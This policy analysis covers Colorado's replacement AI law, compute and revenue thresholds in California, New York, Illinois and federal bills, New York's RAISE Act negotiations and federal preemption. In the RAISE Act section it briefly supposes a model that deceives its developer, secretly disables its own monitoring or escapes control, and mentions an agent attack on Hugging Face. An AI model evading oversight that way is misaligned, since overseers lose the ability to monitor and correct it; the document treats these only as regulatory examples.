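Colorado also postponed an AI law before it took effect, then replaced it with a weaker one. The state passed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. Like the European rules, it covered high-risk systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It required companies that built or used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it also required annual impact assessments.

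Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree in their 2025 regular session, and in a special session they agreed only to delay the law to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). A working group that included lawmakers and the governor's office then tried to reach an agreement.

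CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and that it had broad support from both parties. The 2024 Act never took effect. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, but companies must still keep records and tell people about automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

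The new law also reduces a developer's liability when someone else misuses its product. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that liability now depends on each company's share of the fault, and that developers are liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. Under the old law's joint liability, one company could have had to pay for harm another had helped cause.

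People cited cost more openly as a reason for retreat in Colorado than in Brussels. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry said the 2024 Act would drive companies away from the state. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) also points to scrutiny from the federal government and Governor Polis. The legislature clearly went back on an agreement, since it passed specific duties and repealed several of them two years later. The case is weaker for Polis, who had early reservations.

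In Colorado, the first delay gave opponents time to renegotiate the duties themselves. The EU has so far kept most of its high-risk duties, although companies have until December 2027 to ask for more changes.

SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Enforcement also depends on detailed rules from the attorney general, and in June 2026 LawFuel reported that a court stay was delaying them.

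## Who is covered: compute and revenue thresholds

The EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's first AI law covered companies according to what they used AI for. Laws on frontier models mostly cover companies according to how much computing power they used to train a model and, since 2025, their revenue. These thresholds determine which companies have to pay to comply and so have a reason to oppose the law.

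### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, counted in FLOP. For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes about 2 operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4 more.

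Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Austria's regulator RTR reached the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well under the 10^26 that American laws use.

A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware use by multiplying the hours its chips ran by the operations they performed per hour. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives a European Commission example of a model that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips and used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 490 trillion operations per chip per second, roughly half of an H100's peak rate, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

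*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommended that developers report both estimates. A large gap between them could reveal a mistake or a false declaration.

### The thresholds compared

| Rule | Test | Known developers it catches |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023, rescinded in January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Probably none of the general-purpose models on sale in 2023 |
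| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Meta, and probably OpenAI and Google |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | None, because of the veto |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably Google |
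| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or a model distilled from one; developer must have spent over $5 million on one such model and over $100 million in total | None, because New York amended it before it took effect |
| RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, from January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315, signed in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably Google |
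| Federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; "large" developers have over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months; "very large" ones have over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | None yet; its sponsors are aiming at a "handful of companies" |

The names in the last column are partly inferred, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Digital Magazin reports that the Commission puts GPT-4 and Gemini on a scale similar to Llama 3 405B, but that nobody has published official figures for them. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that the Illinois law covers, and California and New York use the same tests. Meta has well over $500 million in revenue, so whether the state laws cover it depends on whether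 it has trained a model above 10^26.

The EU also uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this is the compute developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters. A model trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP generally comes under the Act's copyright and documentation duties but not its safety duties.

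### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August 2024. The bill would have required the developer of a covered model to have a written safety protocol, the ability to shut the model down and, from 2026, an annual outside audit. It would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

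Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, responded to complaints about its burden by pointing to the dollar thresholds, which would have exempted most start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly told developers below those thresholds in his *Guide to SB 1047* that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the law did not apply to them "at all". Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar threshold, according to a legal briefing on Publicnow (2024).

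Wiener and Mowshowitz were right about who would have had to comply, but exempt companies could still have been affected. The developer of a covered model would also have had to consider the risks from copies that other people had modified or combined with other software. A cautious developer might have stopped releasing its models for download. A start-up that built its product on such models would then have lost its supplier, even though the bill imposed no duties on the start-up.

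Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. A large model would have faced strict standards even when it performed "the most basic functions".

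These objections support different laws. If small models can be just as dangerous, a safety law should cover more developers. If the danger depends on the setting, the law should instead regulate the hospital or power company that uses the model. But rules for users would do little to prevent some of the harms in SB 1047, since someone who wants a chatbot's help with a biological weapon is unlikely to follow them.

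Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. The law uses the same 10^26 threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue, so his doubts about model size cannot fully explain why he rejected SB 1047. The duties changed much more, as SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, mandatory audit or ban on releasing a dangerous model. It also followed a report on frontier AI policy that Newsom had commissioned, which gave him some of the evidence he had said was missing.

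SB 53 does little about the specialised models that worried him. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the law covers only foundation models, which developers train on broad data and design for general use. A model built only to design proteins would fall outside it, however much compute its developer used. President Biden's executive order had addressed this risk with its lower threshold for biological models.

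The legislature partly accepted Newsom's argument about smaller developers. It wrote in SB 53 that their models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need another law.

Newsom's veto is a weak example of agreement breaking down. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wrote this in his veto letter, and he had not promised to sign the bill.

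### From training costs to company revenue

SB 53 has two levels of duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must publish basic information about each new model, report serious safety incidents and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. A frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

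Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion from investors, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $100 million a year. The model could be as dangerous as one from OpenAI, but the laboratory would not have to publish a safety framework or tell California what risks it had found. It would have to report a serious incident, but the state could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to.

New York's original law would have treated this laboratory as a large developer. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the RAISE Act first defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amendments replaced that test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendments kept an exemption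 for universities doing academic research, which California does not have.

The revenue test can also lag behind a company's growth. A developer that earns $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

Legislators had practical reasons for choosing revenue. A company already has its revenue figure for the previous year when it plans its next model. The test also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a large technology company cannot avoid the duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. Companies above the threshold can also afford the staff to comply.

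The cost test in SB 1047 had its own weakness, because the price of computing changes. At the speed in the Commission's H100 example, 10^26 operations would take about 57 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the training would cost about $114 million, enough for SB 1047 to cover the model. If the price fell to $1.50, the same training would cost about $85 million and the model would be exempt. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act avoid this problem because their definition of a frontier model contains no dollar figure.

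A June 2026 discussion draft in Congress applied its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, lowered the revenue test to $50 million and added a minimum of $1 billion in AI development spending, both measured over the previous 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

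Under this test, the laboratory with $3 billion from investors would be a large developer once it had spent $1 billion of it. A laboratory that had spent as much but sold nothing would still avoid most of the duties. The change would also exempt some companies that the states cover. A company with $800 million in annual revenue that had spent only $600 million on AI development in three years would be a large developer in California but not under the FRONTIER Act.

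### What training compute misses

The technical case against compute thresholds has strengthened since legislators chose them. Erben and colleagues found that a model's capabilities had become less closely linked to the compute used in pre-training, its long initial training on text and other data.

One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model acquires many of the large one's abilities with much less compute. Suppose the large model took 2 × 10^26 operations and the small one took another 5 × 10^24. Under the EU's guidelines, the developer must count the large model's compute too, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). SB 53 counts a model's original training and later modifications, but it doesn't mention a separate teacher model.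 A developer in California could argue that its small model used only 5 × 10^24 operations and needs no transparency report.

New York's original RAISE Act closed this gap by covering any model that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, but the legislature removed the provision when it aligned the law with California's.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Llama 3 405B, a third of the original compute would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. California's definition appears to require the company itself to have used more than 10^26 operations, so many more companies could modify a powerful model there without becoming frontier developers.

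Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is less of a gap because the state laws count it. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its initial training and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would be over the American threshold. Deciding what to include in the total is harder, because much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts, many of which developers may discard. Erben and colleagues suggested counting all computation that directly contributes to adjusting the model, with exceptions only under clear criteria. They also warned that any definition would encourage developers to find designs that comply with its wording but avoid its purpose.

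None of the thresholds counts inference compute, the computing a trained model uses to answer questions. OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could give better answers if it spent more computing on each problem. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and given an hour to work on a task might therefore outperform one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 that answers at once, though only the second would be a frontier model under California law.

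Training methods also improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. That is an argument for lowering the thresholds. But spending on training has grown so quickly that more and more models exceed them, which is an argument for raising them.

### The EU's unfinished revision

In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives a second-hand count of more than 30 in May, attributed to the research group Epoch AI. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 when the Illinois law passed, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

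Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They thought the lower threshold covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A shorter list would let the AI Office's small safety unit examine each model more closely.

If the projections are right, though, a threshold of 10^26 would cover more than 20 models by 2027. The study therefore also proposed a review twice a year and suggested that the EU could tie the threshold to the largest known training run. If the threshold were a tenth of that run, and the largest model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This would keep the list short without constant legislation, but a competitor's latest training run could bring a company under the rules or remove it from them.

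Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that by July 2025 France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief EU governments that September. By April 2026 it had not committed to a change, although it could make one without reopening the whole Act.

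Both governments had voted for the Act with the 10^25 threshold, so their request meets the test for a breakdown. The request was also reasonable, because the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and researchers with no national company to protect wanted the same change.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but reply that a threshold only has to identify the models worth examining. A developer can estimate training compute before training a model, but can measure dangerous capabilities only afterwards. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know that a model will pass the threshold one to three weeks before the main training begins. They call compute the best proxy currently available and judge that the alternatives do worse on the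 qualities regulators need.

Other studies in the same series for the Commission considered additional criteria. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposed combining tests of capability with tests of safety. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposed a way to measure how widely people use a model, since even a modest bias can do great harm across millions of users. Both criteria would identify risks that training compute misses. But a regulator cannot test a model before it exists or measure its use before release, so neither criterion could replace an early compute threshold.

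The defence works well for the EU because its threshold is only a first filter. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. If a distilled model turned out to be unusually good at cyberattacks, the AI Office could bring it under the safety duties.

California has no such second step. SB 53 gives officials no power to add a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations or to exempt a harmless one trained with 2 × 10^26. The threshold alone determines whether a model is covered, so the objections about distillation and inference compute matter much more there.

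Regulators may also struggle to find models that developers never declare. Cloud companies know roughly how much computing their customers use, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act lets officials demand that information. The researchers also suggest protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform suspiciously well for the compute their developers report.

### What the thresholds did for each coalition

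A high threshold makes a bill easier to pass because most companies have no compliance costs. The California Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Illinois's SB 315 passed the House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 in May 2026, according to anintent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits* (2026), which credits NBC News. The Illinois result is more impressive because SB 315 requires annual independent audits, a duty that New York had dropped two months earlier.

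The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have cited the exemption in arguing for the bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill covered only the companies building the most powerful models, "not the startups and innovators", and praised the decision to tie coverage to research spending.

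SB 1047 also exempted most start-ups, but that was not enough to save it. Opponents could still object to its shutdown requirement, its restrictions on release or its possible effect on downloadable models. The audit requirement alone probably was not the decisive problem, since Illinois later enacted one almost unanimously. By then, though, California and New York had passed similar transparency laws, so the covered companies had less to lose from a third.

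A fixed threshold also postpones part of the argument about who should be covered. In 2023 a threshold of 10^26 operations applied to hardly anyone, so a legislator could support it without deciding whether the tenth-largest developer should have to comply. Once 30 models exceed the threshold, legislators have to decide, and the companies affected will have products to protect and lawyers to help them.

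The laws differ in who can change the thresholds and in which direction. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, although the European Parliament and member governments can object. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official could only raise the thresholds, and PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* says that the official would have to review them at least every two years. Because the official could exempt companies but not cover more of them, Congress would have to pass another law if better training methods made models below the 10^26 threshold dangerous.

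California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The legislature would have to enact any change. If the department recommended replacing the revenue threshold with one based on research spending, well-funded laboratories that had no reason to fight SB 53 in 2025 would have a reason to fight it in 2027.

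## New York's RAISE Act: deadlines, publication and fines

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025. The vote was 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Governor Kathy Hochul would sign the bill only if the legislature agreed to rewrite it, so the law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 has the same name but almost entirely new text.

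### The bill that passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the bill. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required a large developer to write a safety plan before releasing a frontier model and publish it with sensitive passages removed. The developer would also have had to send the plan to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, which could have demanded a version with far fewer redactions, and keep records of its safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them.

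The bill would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The companies that made a similar promise at Seoul set their own limits on risk, but under the bill New York's attorney general could have asked a court to rule that a risk was unreasonable.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, as first introduced, provided for an audit report and for protections for employees. Legislators dropped both before the bill passed, so the audit, an expensive duty, was never part of the bargaining with Hochul.

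Despite the large majorities, the bill could still change. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, expected a lobbying campaign like the one against California's SB 1047. It explained that a New York governor can negotiate a chapter amendment, in which she signs the bill as passed and legislative leaders promise to enact her changes afterwards. The promise is not legally binding, but no legislature has broken one. Hochul had used chapter amendments to change about one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any of her predecessors.

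### From 72 hours to 15 days and back

In December 2025 Hochul sent back a draft that replaced the whole bill with language taken almost word for word from California's SB 53. The sponsors had wanted a stronger law than California's. Legislators understood the draft as a take-it-or-leave-it offer and thought a veto likely if they refused, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). The two sides still reached a compromise, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December.

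Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* is the main source for the terms of Governor Hochul's draft, and City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) is the main source for the terms of the compromise. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the final text.

| Subject | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | Agreement, 19 December 2025 | Amendment, signed 27 March 2026 |
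|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour warning to police or another suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| What the company must report | Incidents it knows of or reasonably believes have happened, including some that only raise the risk of harm | Only incidents that have definitely happened | Incidents it knows of or reasonably believes have happened | Same as the agreement |
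| Safety plan | Publish before release | Publish, and review every year | Publish in "detail", but not necessarily before release | Same, with summaries of risk assessments due by release day |
| Unsafe models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban | No ban |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Same, and only for large frontier developers |
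| New state office | None | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Same office, with power to make rules |

The sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline and gained an office that was not in their own bill. They also got the word "approach" in Hochul's draft replaced with the stronger "handle", so a safety plan must explain how the company will handle each risk.

The bill's supporters lost the release ban, which was probably its most expensive requirement because it could have kept a finished model off the market for months. Part of the ban survives because a large developer must follow its own published plan. If that plan rules out releasing a model above a certain level of risk, the attorney general can fine the company for releasing one. But the company can change the plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

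The law also keeps part of the duty to publish before release. Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that companies no longer have to publish the safety plan before release. They must still publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results by the day of release. Google's delayed model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have missed this deadline.

The cut in fines may matter less than the apparent loss of injunctions. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a repeat violation fell from 0.3 percent of revenue to 0.03 percent, and neither would be likely to stop a profitable release. An injunction would, and the June bill let the attorney general seek one. The amended law's section on violations mentions only financial penalties.

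When Hochul signed the bill, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This was a fair criticism of the release ban, because a developer could not have known which risks a court would consider unreasonable. But the lack of specificity does not explain why she wanted to cut the maximum fine by at least 90 percent or give companies five times as long to report an incident.

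### What a 72-hour clock demands

The sponsors kept the deadline but accepted a much narrower definition of an incident. Under the June bill, the theft of a model's weights counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if it had not hurt anyone. So did a critical failure of the company's controls. The final law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
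- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

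Only deception can count as an incident before harm has occurred. A developer might therefore not have to report an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, because it could argue that the attack injured nobody and that the model had not deceived anyone. A containment failure that led to a real attack would have been easier to classify as an incident under the June bill.

The reporting period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose engineers discover on a Friday evening that a model has secretly disabled its own monitoring, and by midnight they have ruled out an ordinary software fault and concluded that the behaviour is dangerous. Their report is due by midnight on Monday. By then they will probably know what the model did, but perhaps not why, or whether other copies have done the same.

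The report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company may amend it later. Under Hochul's draft, a company could have investigated until it was certain before the 15 days began. If the investigation took two weeks, the state might not have heard about the event until day 29.

Deciding when a suspicion has become a reasonable belief is harder. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to set up procedures for distinguishing technical bugs from critical safety incidents in time. The rule also slightly favors companies that monitor their models badly, since they may never learn enough to trigger the deadline.

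A short deadline is useful because a dangerous behaviour in one model may also appear in others. If officials hear of it within three days, they can warn other developers in time for them to act. The amended law also makes early reporting safer for the company. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and a reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation if it turns out to be wrong.

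The argument for waiting is that the specialists who must contain an incident are often the only people who can explain it. An early report may identify the wrong cause, and companies afraid of fines may report every odd result, leaving a new office with many false alarms. These objections would be strong against a duty to explain an incident fully within 72 hours, but they are much weaker against a short notice that the company can correct. Cybersecurity rules already use a similar timetable, as MultiState noted, and the EU's Code of Practice has an even shorter deadline for the most urgent cases.

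### Who lobbied Hochul

The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 to oppose AI regulation in New York, according to Lapowsky. WRVO (2025) reported during the talks that industry lobbyists had told Hochul the bill was vague and could stifle innovation. Julie Samuels, who leads the trade group Tech:NYC, argued that if New York followed California, the two states would create a national standard.

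A common standard saves money because one safety plan can serve both states. But the large developers already had to obey California's law, so copying it would mainly have let a second attorney general punish them. Sources told Lapowsky that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording, so Hochul's draft went further than the local industry had asked.

Both sides also raised money for Hochul. Industry groups that wanted the changes held fundraisers for her, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025), and Bores held one that brought in $250,000. Her spokesperson said that donations had "no impact on government decisions". In a letter published by Tech Oversight (2025), a group of parents urged her to sign the bill unchanged. Some of them blamed chatbots and social media for their children's deaths.

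OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the compromise. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the New York Times that he still preferred a federal standard but that having similar laws in New York and California was "a big step in the right direction".

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan while he negotiated with Hochul. Leading the Future, a super PAC that can spend unlimited sums on elections, began running advertisements against him the week Hochul sent back her draft. The advertisements claimed that the RAISE Act would "crush jobs", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, but OpenAI itself later praised the law. One person who had seen Hochul's draft told Lapowsky that the super PAC had "scared her", but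 described this as a gut reaction.

Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat Bores. Groups that favour AI safety rules spent more than $19 million to help him, including over $13 million from a PAC that Anthropic indirectly funds, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, 39 percent to 35 percent.

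The result is weak evidence that the attacks worked. Lasher was the favourite from the start, with Hochul's endorsement and at least $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent the day before the vote, so the attacks may have helped him by making him better known. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his "cues" from either AI company. He also pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores, according to Rogelberg's (2026) *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

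The money may still have affected politicians elsewhere. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal. He thought Leading the Future wanted legislators to know it would target anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, a month before the primary in Manhattan, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law builds on those of California and New York and adds a duty that neither has. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The maximum fines are the same as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

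New York can fine a company that ignores its safety plan, but only if the state finds out. Illinois fills this gap by requiring an auditor to check whether a company keeps its own commitments. A company with an undemanding plan could still pass easily.

According to Particle News, OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while trade groups objected to its effects on liability and open-source work and worried about the standards auditors would use. Legislators delayed the audits until January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. The delay gives companies time to prepare and opponents time to seek changes, as they did in Colorado.

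Illinois therefore shows that bargaining over costs does not always weaken a law, although its legislators had two earlier laws to build on. New York's case is more mixed. Its legislature weakened terms it had endorsed, but it did so under threat of a veto, and Hochul had never endorsed the June text.

The rewrite also added duties. Large developers must pay for the new office and send it, normally every three months, the same kind of summary of internal risks that California requires. The summary requirement came from Hochul's draft, so her draft was not weaker in every respect. Smaller frontier developers must now report incidents too.

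The office can also make rules "as needed", a broad power that California's law does not give its own agency. The June bill required companies to send in their safety plans. The amended law removed that requirement but specifically lets the office consider restoring it.

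## Federal preemption and the FRONTIER Act

New York gave its new office the power to write further rules for AI developers, but Congress could take that power away through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law partly or completely. Suppose a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. If the law set only a floor, it would displace only weaker state rules, and New York could still shorten the time to 48 hours. No state could set a stricter deadline if the law set a ceiling.

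Many of the people who fought over preemption in 2026 wanted similar duties for developers but disagreed about whether states could go further. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat in the House of Representatives, said in September that large developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

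Technology companies want one national law so they don't have to check their products against every state's rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that has also estimated the savings from preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA president Matt Schruers argues that states may define the same product differently and that small firms may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

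State legislators answer that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law to replace theirs. Under a federal ceiling, they would also have to wait for Congress whenever a new risk appeared. The federal proposals have narrowed, partly in response to this objection.

| Proposal | What states could no longer do | For how long | Federal safety duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, 2025 | Enforce their own AI laws | 10 years | None |
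| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Regulate how companies develop AI models | 3 years, unless renewed | Yes, also for 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | No end date | Yes, with no end date |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Keep rules weaker than the federal ones | Full text not yet released | Yes, with additions |

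### The moratorium, the executive order and Utah

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the campaign for the moratorium, which its supporters had put into a budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the moratorium from the bill. The vote did not mean that all 99 senators opposed every form of preemption. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reported that by March 2026 Blackburn was proposing her own bill to preempt state laws, which also included protections for children and creators.

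After a second attempt in Congress failed, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that an executive order alone cannot block state laws. The order could still make such laws more expensive for states to pass. Colorado, for example, replaced its AI Act before any court had ruled on the lawsuits xAI and the Justice Department brought against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

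In Utah the administration intervened before a bill had passed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked in sales at Google, had proposed HB 286, which used the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. It would also have required companies with popular chatbots that minors might use to have a child-protection plan.

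The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The same article reports that the bill then died in the Senate and that the White House had helped to stop it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it. Both accounts could be true if he withdrew the bill when it had no chance of passing.

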